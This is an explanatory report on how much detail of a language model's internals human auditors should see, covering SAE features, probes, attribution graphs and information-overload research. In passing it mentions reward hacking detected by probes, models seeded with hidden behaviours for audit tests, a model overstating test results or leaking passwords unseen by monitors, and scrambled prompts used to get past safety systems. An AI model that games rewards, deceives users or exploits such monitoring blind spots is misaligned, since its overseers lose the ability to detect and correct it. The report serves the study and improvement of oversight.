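# How Much Detail of a Model's Internals Human Auditors Should See

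## What are model internals, and at what levels of detail can an auditor see them?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and its abilities come from those numbers rather than from rules an engineer wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how neural networks work inside, notes that developers do not need to understand the resulting model and in almost all cases do not. A company can therefore release a model without knowing everything it will do. One response is to audit the model, which means examining it for faults or for hidden behaviour that ordinary use does not bring out. Here an *auditor* is always a person, and an AI program doing the same job is an *auditing agent*.

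*Black-box* tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor types prompts and reads the replies. *White-box* tools reach the *model internals*, which are the numbers inside the model. These tools are appealing because a model can produce an innocent-looking reply through a computation that would worry anyone who understood it. But a reply of a few hundred words can involve over a billion of these numbers, so someone has to decide how far to condense them before an auditor sees them. The auditor needs few enough numbers to make sense of, but condensing them too far may remove the one that mattered. How much detail helps auditors catch problems is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one auditing job to another.

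Most people who can see inside the leading models work for the companies that make them. Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have also gained some access. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, chiefly for OpenAI's own staff, according to passages of OpenAI's statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers) and transcripts of earlier runs. It acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with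 OpenAI* that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, called the scopes "very narrow" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026); OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Public bodies have less access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and when a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, declined to supply the missing material.

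### The parts of a model

Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download from Meta, is a convenient example. It has the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists for Meta's 70-billion-weight design.

*Weights* are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. One weight might determine how much one entry in the model's working representation of a word counts towards a neuron's output. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change from token to token. For example, the activations at the word "bank" differ depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings". An auditor who asks what happened during a particular reply is asking about activations.

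The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, adds the results of its own calculations to them, and passes the updated list to the next layer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and its list has 8,192 numbers.

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" comes up again, a type of head called an induction head finds the token that followed "Harry" last time and makes "Potter" a likelier continuation. *Neurons* are in the other part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). A neuron takes in the whole list and produces one number, which is large when the pattern it responds to is present. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's research agenda from Oxford, mentions "knowledge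 neurons" that store particular facts. One of these might produce a large number whenever the text calls for the capital of France.

Tidy neurons like that are the exception. Researchers found early on that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is an attempt to get around this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

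a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of activations at one token, and b is a constant list. Each d is a fixed direction, written as a list the same length as a, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present at this token. Training pushes nearly all the f's to zero. A direction d with its reading f is called a *feature*, and researchers hope that each feature responds to one concept a person would recognise. Anthropic's best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held it at a high value, the model kept returning to the bridge in conversation. Changing activations in this way while the model runs is called *steering*. The dictionary can hold millions of features, though training a second SAE on the same model may produce a partly different set.

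A *circuit* is a set of connected units that carry out one identifiable computation. One circuit, which Barez counts among the field's landmarks, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress "John" as a candidate, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

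A *probe* is a simple classifier that somebody trains on activations to output one score. Many probes amount to a weighted sum,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + c)),

in which w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation in a, c is a constant, and the formula squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. For an example from September 2026, there is Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task by some form of cheating. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies it, and built probes that pick up the signal while a model is working.

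With an SAE, researchers break the model's activations into parts and then try to work out what each part represents. With a probe, they start from a concept they already care about and look for a trace of it in the model. Sharkey and colleagues describe these approaches as identifying the roles of components and identifying components for given roles. A probe for lying gives an auditor a score only for lying, and no probe will exist for a fault that nobody thought of.

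### Three levels of detail

An auditor seldom meets any of this raw. Somebody builds a display, and the display has a grain.

A *unit-level view* shows single neurons or single SAE features, for instance in a list with entries like "feature 20,114, medical advice, 6.2". A *component-level view* shows larger parts: attention heads, layers, circuits, or groups of related features. Examples include a diagram of the heads that pass the name "Mary" along and a chart of how much each of the 80 layers contributed to an answer. An *aggregate view* compresses many internal readings into a few scores, rankings or trends. The simplest example is a probe's output, and another is a line chart of the average probe score over a week of use.

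Many researchers use "component" for any part of a network, whatever its size, including SAE features. In this report, features count as units because a feature is the smallest thing an SAE display shows.

The borders are not perfectly sharp either. Mathematically, a linear probe and an SAE feature are much the same object, a direction in activation space with a reading attached. They differ in how they are presented to the auditor. An SAE feature appears as one of thousands, and the auditor has to judge what it means. With a probe, the auditor sees only a score on a question its makers chose beforehand, and none of the thousands of activations that went into it.

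The three levels describe how much detail an auditor is shown, not natural divisions of the network. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a neural network "at its joints" and conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the right units. Neurons and heads mix several functions, and some representations seem to spread across more than one layer. A display at any of the three levels can therefore be clear and still divide the model poorly.

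### A count for one reply

The levels differ widely in how much an auditor would have to read. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP neurons each, which gives 2,293,760 neuron readings per token. A reply of 500 tokens, somewhat under 400 English words, produces 1,146,880,000 readings. At one reading a second, without stopping, an auditor would need a little over 36 years to get through them, not counting the readings for the prompt.

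| View | What the display holds | Per token | For a 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | Every MLP neuron in all 80 layers | 2,293,760 | 1,146,880,000 |
| Unit-level | The 50 most active SAE features at one layer | 50 | 25,000 |
| Component-level | Attention heads (80 layers × 64), one reading each | 5,120 | 5,120 if averaged over the reply |
| Component-level | Layers, one reading each | 80 | 80 if averaged over the reply |
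| Aggregate | One probe | 1 | 1 after pooling |

The SAE shrinks the unit-level view by a factor of more than 45,000, which is a large part of its attraction. Much of that reduction comes from looking at only one layer and cutting the list at 50. With an SAE on every layer, the same rule would give two million readings per reply. Even with 25,000 readings per reply, an auditor checking one per second would need almost seven hours for a single reply.

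The row for attention heads looks manageable because someone has already summarised each head as one number. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one. A 500-token reply therefore produces 125,250 weights per head, or about 641 million across all 5,120 heads, not counting attention to the prompt. Without summaries, the amount an auditor would have to read at the component level is of the same order of magnitude as for the full set of neurons.

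At one layer, the probe takes in 8,192 activations per token and returns one score, so a 500-token reply yields 500 scores, which the probe's designer has to pool into one. Averaging can hide a six-token lie in a long, otherwise honest answer, while taking the maximum can flag a whole reply because of one odd token. Either way, the auditor sees a single figure such as 0.31 and would need to know the pooling rule to interpret it.

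### What else varies between displays

Granularity is the size of the parts a display shows. It is easy to confuse with the display's other properties, and the count above mixes some of these properties together.

The number of items a view shows is separate from how fine-grained it is. A unit-level view can show a single neuron, while a component-level grid of every attention head has 5,120 cells. The Predictive Concept Decoder, a fine-grained tool that Barez describes, compresses activations to 16 active concepts before a second network answers questions from them.

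What an auditor sees also depends on the rule that selects the items. A list of fifty features out of a million could contain those with the highest activations, those that differ most between a suspect reply and a sound one, or those returned by a search for "deception". These lists are equally long and detailed, but they might share no features. Ranking by strength will bury an informative feature that is only weakly active, and ranking by difference requires a sound reply for comparison. Whoever writes the rule, whether a person or an auditing agent, judges what is relevant before the auditor begins, and the auditor can't correct a bad judgement by studying the list carefully.

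Format is separate from level of detail. A reading of 0.83 for an attention head can appear as a numeral, as a dark square in a grid, or as a sentence saying that the head is following an earlier name. A sentence is not necessarily a coarser view than a numeral, since it may describe one neuron or the whole model. But words add an interpretation that the numeral lacks. In work that Barez cites, GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and an auditor who reads one is trusting GPT-4's guess as well as the reading. *Activation descriptions* involve even more interpretation. They are plain-language accounts of what a set of activations represents, written by a model trained for the purpose.

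These distinctions affect how to interpret evidence. Suppose one group of auditors gets a table of 200 SAE features, another gets a single coloured warning light, and the second group catches more faults. The groups differ in granularity, but also in the number of items, how they were selected and how they were presented, so the result does not show which difference helped. A fair test would change only the granularity, for example by comparing twenty features with twenty groups of features, chosen by the same rule and laid out in the same table. Few studies come close to this, so most findings about "more detail" reflect several differences at once.

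A display can also change its level of detail. Barez proposes that it should adapt to the expert, who might start with a high-level description and ask for more detail about the mechanism as needed. Moving from a summary to the readings behind it is called *drill-down*. The proposal is reasonable but untested, since it is part of an agenda for a system that does not exist yet.

### Screening, diagnosis and verification

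What an auditor needs to see depends on the job in hand, and "audit" covers at least three.

*Screening* means going through many cases to find the few that deserve attention. If an AI medical assistant gives 10,000 replies a day, nobody will examine the model's internals for each one, so the auditor needs a quick way to find the replies that probably have problems.

*Diagnosis* is the search for a cause once a case looks suspect. In a hypothetical example from Barez, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics. The model's features for lung infection are strongly active and those for air travel are inactive, which suggests that the model did not take the flight into account. A score of 0.9 for "probably wrong" would have directed the doctor to the right case but would not have identified the flight as the missing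 factor.

*Verification* means testing an existing explanation, which might come from a colleague, an auditing agent or the developer. In the case of the coughing patient, an auditor could use steering to raise the air-travel features and see whether the advice changes. If it stays the same, that is evidence against the account of the neglected flight. Sharkey and colleagues make validation the last of three steps in reverse engineering, after breaking the network into parts and describing what the parts do. They add that when a description fails its test, either the description or the way researchers divided up the network may be wrong. An auditor who can see only the finished description cannot tell which.

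These jobs overlap in practice, and one audit may include all of them in an afternoon, but their requirements differ. Screening needs to be fast enough to cover thousands of cases. Diagnosis can take hours on one case but needs enough detail to distinguish between possible causes. Verification requires the particular readings on which the explanation depends, and preferably some way to change them.

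Two figures describe how well an auditor or tool screens for faults. The *hit rate* is the share of real faults flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases flagged. Neither is very informative alone, because an auditor could get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of the medical assistant's 10,000 replies contain a serious error, and a probe has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The probe flags 90 of the bad replies and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 85% of its 585 alarms are false. This happens even with good tools when faults are rare, and it is one reason screening leads so quickly to diagnosis, since someone has to work out which alarms are real.

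The same two figures also work for verification, where the hit rate is the share of false explanations that the auditor rejects and the false-alarm rate is the share of true ones that the auditor rejects. They fit diagnosis less well, because an auditor can be right that a model is faulty but wrong about why. A study of diagnosis therefore has to check the cause that the auditor names. All these measures require someone to know the correct answer in advance. Nobody does with a commercial model, so researchers plant faults in models and count how many an auditor or an auditing agent finds. AuditBench, for example, is a collection of language models with hidden behaviours built in for this purpose.

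## What does each level of detail reveal and hide?

Choosing a display would be easier if there were only one sensible way to divide a network into parts, because an auditor could then simply look at those parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of such units *canonical* if it is unique (no rival set would do as well), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Researchers hoped at first that neurons and attention heads would qualify, and later that SAE features would, but neither hope has held up.

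### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Suppose a model has two neurons and needs three concepts. It could represent rivers with the first neuron alone, taxes with the second alone, and chess with both at 0.7. This works as long as rivers and taxes seldom come up together. But an auditor who sees only the first neuron at 0.7 can't tell whether the text is about chess or slightly about rivers. Even seeing both neurons wouldn't always help, because a text that involves both rivers and taxes at 0.7 looks exactly like one about chess.

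Larger parts of a network also mix functions. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for circuits down to single neurons and finds that many neurons inside components that coarser methods rate as important are irrelevant to the task. A diagram with ten highlighted components may therefore suggest that a behaviour needs far more of the network than it does.

### How an SAE divides things up

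Training an SAE means adjusting its dictionary until a loss is as small as possible. With a for the model's activations, â for the SAE's reconstruction of them and f for the feature readings, a common form is

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the readings multiplied by a coefficient, λ. (Some SAEs instead allow a fixed number of active features.) With a high λ, the SAE describes each token with a few features but loses information. With a low λ, it copies the activations well, but the list of active features becomes too long to be useful. Neither term measures whether a feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, so any such correspondence is at best a by-product of training.

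An example from Leask and colleagues shows how an SAE's sparsity penalty can favour a combined feature over the simpler concepts that make it up. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square by turning on "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine can have a feature for every combination and turn on only "blue square". If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has a reading of 1, the penalty for the pair is 2λ. The combined direction is the diagonal of a square with sides of 1, so its penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the one with the combined feature has the lower loss.

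A larger dictionary also leads to *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features replace one broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. An auditor who found only the digits feature would underestimate how much base64 a model was handling.

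Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The average number of features active at a token rose only from about 35 in the smallest SAE to 44 in the largest, while the reconstruction error fell by more than half. An auditor's list of active features for one token would stay about the same length, but its entries would come from a dictionary 128 times as large.

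Some of the additional features were new rather than finer versions of the old ones, so small dictionaries are incomplete. When the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some reduced the error by adding information that the smaller SAE lacked, and others increased it by duplicating what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

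The features of a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE to see whether those directions were themselves combinations. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini identified which of five features they came from 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. They may themselves be divisible, since the second SAE has the same kind of loss as the first. The study covers two fairly small models, and the researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several SAE sizes and using whichever suits the task.

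### Features that stay silent

An auditor who knows about splitting can look for the other pieces, but a related fault is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named it *feature absorption*, and it affects concepts that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would have to turn on both at that word. As with the blue square, the sparsity term is lower if the SAE builds "starts with S" into the direction for "short" and leaves the general feature off. This research ran in parallel with the work on composite features. Chanin and colleagues cite an early write-up of the Einstein experiment, the two papers share an author, and both attribute their findings to the sparsity term.

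The first experiment produced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second feature could occur only together with the first, the SAE's version of the first did not activate whenever the second was present.

The same thing happened in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. That feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction. They found absorption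 in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are clear, but the mechanism requires only a general feature and a more specific one beneath it. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for deceiving the user and a specific one for overstating test results. An auditor who watches the general feature could see no activation while the model overstates a test result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise concludes that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

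Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how often features fail to activate on text that should activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. The average was 92% to 94% in SAEs with 65,000 features and 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 of the tested features had a clear meaning according to an automated score. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain the misses. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. But the test excluded rare features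 and those that depend on longer context, which made up 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Features for a rarely used hidden behaviour would probably be among those excluded.

Features can also activate on text that lacks the concept they appear to represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how many researchers choose "reasoning" features. When they inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Some seem to track words such as "wait". For the remaining features, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed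 all the tests. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had difficulty distinguishing between features on similar themes for an open Llama 3.1 model. They also found that the results of steering depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. An auditor who uses steering to verify an explanation might therefore get a different answer at a different setting.

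### Does a second SAE find the same features?

The remaining property, uniqueness, is simple to test: train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap for standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30%. They consider this partly avoidable. Their measure pairs off the features of two dictionaries in the best possible way and averages the similarity of the pairs:

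consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here d′ᵢ is the partner of feature direction dᵢ, and a score of 1 means that the dictionaries match. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token scored about 0.80 on activations from a language model. On artificial data whose true features are known, the same design recovered them with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, so some of the instability comes from the SAE's design.

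The 0.80 is ambiguous and is not comparable with the 30%. It could mean that four fifths of the features match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every feature has a partner about 37 degrees away. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that even perfect consistency would not make the labels right. An absorbed feature might well recur in every run with the same gap, because the loss that produces the gap stays the same. Consistency is still useful for an audit, because if one auditor reports that feature 20,114 was active, a second auditor with a freshly trained SAE needs some way to find the equivalent feature.

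### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. An *attribution graph* draws the circuit by adding these connections for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in several stages, and their choices at each stage affect the result.

They start by training a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers using sparse features in place of neurons. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Transcoders only roughly approximate the real layers. In a smaller model, the best version produced the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. For the prompt under study, they therefore add *error nodes*, which make up the difference exactly but have no interpretation. They also freeze attention, so the graph doesn't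 explain why each attention head drew on particular earlier tokens.

Each arrow from one feature to another has a weight, which is the first feature's reading multiplied by the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It drops the plus and minus signs, scales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and puts the results in a table A. It then adds up the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths:

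B = A + A² + A³ + …

If "Digital" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say D", and "say D" supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer, that path contributes 0.3. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the answer, up to a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt, in which the model has to complete an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
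|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of the input to the important nodes that the remaining features explain. The researchers say that their thresholds are arbitrary and that they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

The last stage groups related features. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers merge the three into one box, a *supernode*. Without merging, an auditor can miss what the features have in common. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was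 active on all twelve. "About to say 'during'" reasonably describes what the model is doing each time, but that description fits only the features as a group.

Much of the grouping is up to the analyst. The researchers sometimes group features that respond to similar contexts and sometimes features with similar effects or similar arrows, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. This helps explain a finding but is risky in an audit, where the grouping should not depend on the conclusion. They also put features with several meanings into a group if one meaning fits. Their graph for Michael Jordan's sport includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. They did not measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge. They checked the graphs by suppressing whole supernodes and watching the output, and they usually saw the effects they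 expected. But this does not test whether each feature belongs in its group, and they typically reported the layer range with the largest effect.

The graph leaves some things out. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that it predicts this word because "Sally" came earlier, but not why it attended to the earlier word. An induction head did that, and a plain view of attention heads would show it. The graph also omits inactive features, even when a model makes something up because its "can't answer" feature is inactive. For a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Users who want to get around a safety system have good reason to write prompts like that.

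Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that grouping features by hand takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. Their program uses GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, which costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. Another language model could recognise text belonging to a group about as well when the program had made the groups (82% to 84%) as when people had (82%). On 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the program found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

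Humans make mistakes there too. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. A tidy description is therefore weak evidence that a group is right. The program also ignores the arrows, which can matter a great deal. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions, so its program penalises groups that mix the two. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead sorts features by their responses to a set of related prompts. Automation saves hours of labour, but people still have to decide which features count as similar.

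### Means, maxima and false flags

To see how much pooling can hide, take a feature that averages 0.1 in ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In one reply of 1,000 tokens it reads 8 on two tokens, perhaps where the model copied a password into some code. The mean for the reply is

(998 × 0.1 + 2 × 8) / 1,000 ≈ 0.116

The mean of an ordinary 1,000-token reply varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.3 / √1,000, or about 0.0095. The rise of 0.016 is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual cut-off of two. The maximum of 8, by contrast, is more than 26 standard deviations above the feature's average. The standard error is calculated as if tokens were independent, but neighbouring tokens often have similar readings, which makes the mean noisier and the event even harder to detect from it.

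The maximum has its own blind spot. Suppose the highest reading in an ordinary reply is about 2, and compare the password with a slight rise on every token, as might happen if a model flattered its user throughout:

| Reply | Mean | Rise in standard errors | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.100 | 0 | about 2 |
| Two tokens at 8 | 0.116 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Every token higher by 0.05 | 0.150 | 5.3 | about 2 |

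A display with both columns would reveal both faults but add one more number to read. Ma and colleagues used the maximum in their study of reasoning features because it preserves the most salient reading and is less affected by length and repetition. Length still has some effect. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding a threshold, a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

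Checking more features produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditing tool checks 10,000 features in each reply, and each feature has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A sound reply will produce 10 false flags on average. If one feature correctly signals a fault, it will be one of about 11 flags. For a medical assistant that gives 10,000 replies a day, the tool would produce about 100,000 false flags daily, while a single probe with the same false-alarm rate would produce about ten. A stricter threshold helps, but getting down to one false flag per 100 replies would require a false-alarm rate of one in a million for each feature. Many real but weaker signals would be lost, and finding the right threshold would take millions of sound replies.

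### Starting from the parts or from the question

An SAE suits *bottom-up* work, where an auditor starts with the units and builds an explanation, while a probe suits *top-down* work, where the auditor starts with a question and takes a reading to answer it.

A low-level view can reveal problems that a summary misses, because a summary can show only what its designer thought to measure. A dashboard with probes for lying, sabotage and flattery may look fine while the model gives away customers' addresses. An auditor reading a list of features might notice "home address" without having thought to look for it.

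A defender of summaries can reply that people shape the list of SAE features too. They choose the size of the dictionary, the training text and the penalty for each active feature, and a concept that the SAE missed or absorbed into another feature will not have its own entry. Finding nothing suspicious in the list is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Features have also shown no consistent advantage when auditors already know what fault to look for. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, some on SAE features and some directly on activations. For each question, they chose the probe that did best on a validation set. They chose an SAE probe for 14 questions, and including SAE probes among the options made the final results slightly worse. SAE probes also did not help when data was scarce or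 labels were wrong.

That is good evidence for simple probes, but only where someone already has labelled examples of the fault. It bears less on the original argument, which was about faults nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to searching for unknown faults when they used SAE features to look for flaws in their datasets. The features revealed some flaws, but simpler methods could find them too. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

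The case for summaries starts with the problems of individual SAE features, which vary between training runs, leave gaps in what they capture, and are far too numerous for anyone to read. A probe trained directly on activations avoids the first two problems but still needs good training examples. A summary built from SAE features has all the same gaps, and they aren't visible in its single score.

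SAE features can still give an auditor useful leads even if they are not canonical units. If an odd feature draws attention to a passage where the model leaked a password, the auditor can confirm the leak by reading the passage, and it hardly matters whether another SAE would have the same feature. Instability is a serious problem only when the feature itself is the evidence, for instance when an auditor concludes that a model is honest because the feature did not activate.

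Software can help with the number of units by doing the first reading. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 rate them on several criteria for how interesting they were. The researchers reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model continued the phrase "begins to follow the North", which described a highway, with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already working toward the name of a river. A list of probes would miss this kind of thing. But the researchers had to write the criteria before they saw the graphs, which brings a top-down choice back into a bottom-up method. They did not review the other 990 graphs by hand, so nobody knows how many good leads the filter discarded.

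## Does seeing more of a model's workings help people catch its mistakes?

Even a complete display with accurate readings and correct labels might make an auditor worse at the job, because a person can take in only so much information at once. Researchers studied this problem in shoppers, accountants and managers long before anyone audited a language model.

### Too much information

In everyday speech, *information overload* just means getting too much information. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organisation science and information systems and found several stricter definitions. The classic one compares what a task demands with what a person can handle:

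information-processing requirements > information-processing capacity

This definition usually compares the time needed to process the information with the time available. An auditor is overloaded if they have one hour to get through the 25,000 SAE readings from a single reply, which would take almost seven hours. Some researchers also consider the quality of the information, since ambiguous or unfamiliar material takes more effort than the same amount of plain material. Others ask people whether they feel stressed or confused.

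The best-known claim in this field is that decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. On a chart, this makes an upside-down U. Eppler and Mengis trace the curve to 1967 work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert. According to the theory, people past the peak stop using the extra material in their decisions, lose track of what matters most and have more trouble recalling what they read earlier. The peak may also move, because Schroder and colleagues thought that a fairly heavy load could temporarily increase a person's capacity.

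The evidence for the curve looks more mixed than Eppler and Mengis suggest. They consider it confirmed, though they name several critics. In their 1999 meta-analysis of 31 bankruptcy-prediction experiments, *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang and Lin described earlier results as inconsistent. They suspected that the amount of information was the wrong thing to measure, so they looked at how diverse and repetitive it was, and found that more of either made predictions less accurate. If repetition does the same harm in an audit, the near-duplicate features that SAEs produce by splitting concepts would be a problem even in a short list.

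Researchers have a similar dispute about *choice overload*, the idea that too many options make people choose badly or feel less satisfied. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. It found an average effect of almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely between experiments. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) pooled 99 observations and identified four factors behind this variation, including the complexity of the options and the difficulty of the decision. Choosing a product such as jam is very different from finding a fault in a model, but in both cases an average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm in some settings and real benefits in others.

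The inverted U is also hard to refute, because its defenders can say the load was below the peak if more information helps and past the peak if it hurts. The theory can be tested only if someone predicts beforehand where the peak will be, and nobody has a formula for that. For an audit, it is more useful to ask whether a particular addition to a display helps people catch errors.

### Pricing apartments with the model in view

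In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with 3,800 people across four experiments. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. With one exception, everyone also saw the same rounded prediction. The only difference was in how the researchers presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and its coefficients (how much it adds to the price for each bathroom, square foot and so on) were either visible or hidden. That makes four versions, a 2×2 design. The two-input model was

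price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants saw enough of the model's workings to reproduce every prediction with a calculator, which is a more complete view than any auditor of a language model will get.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each guess, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. Before each of these estimates, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction. A comparison group had no model.

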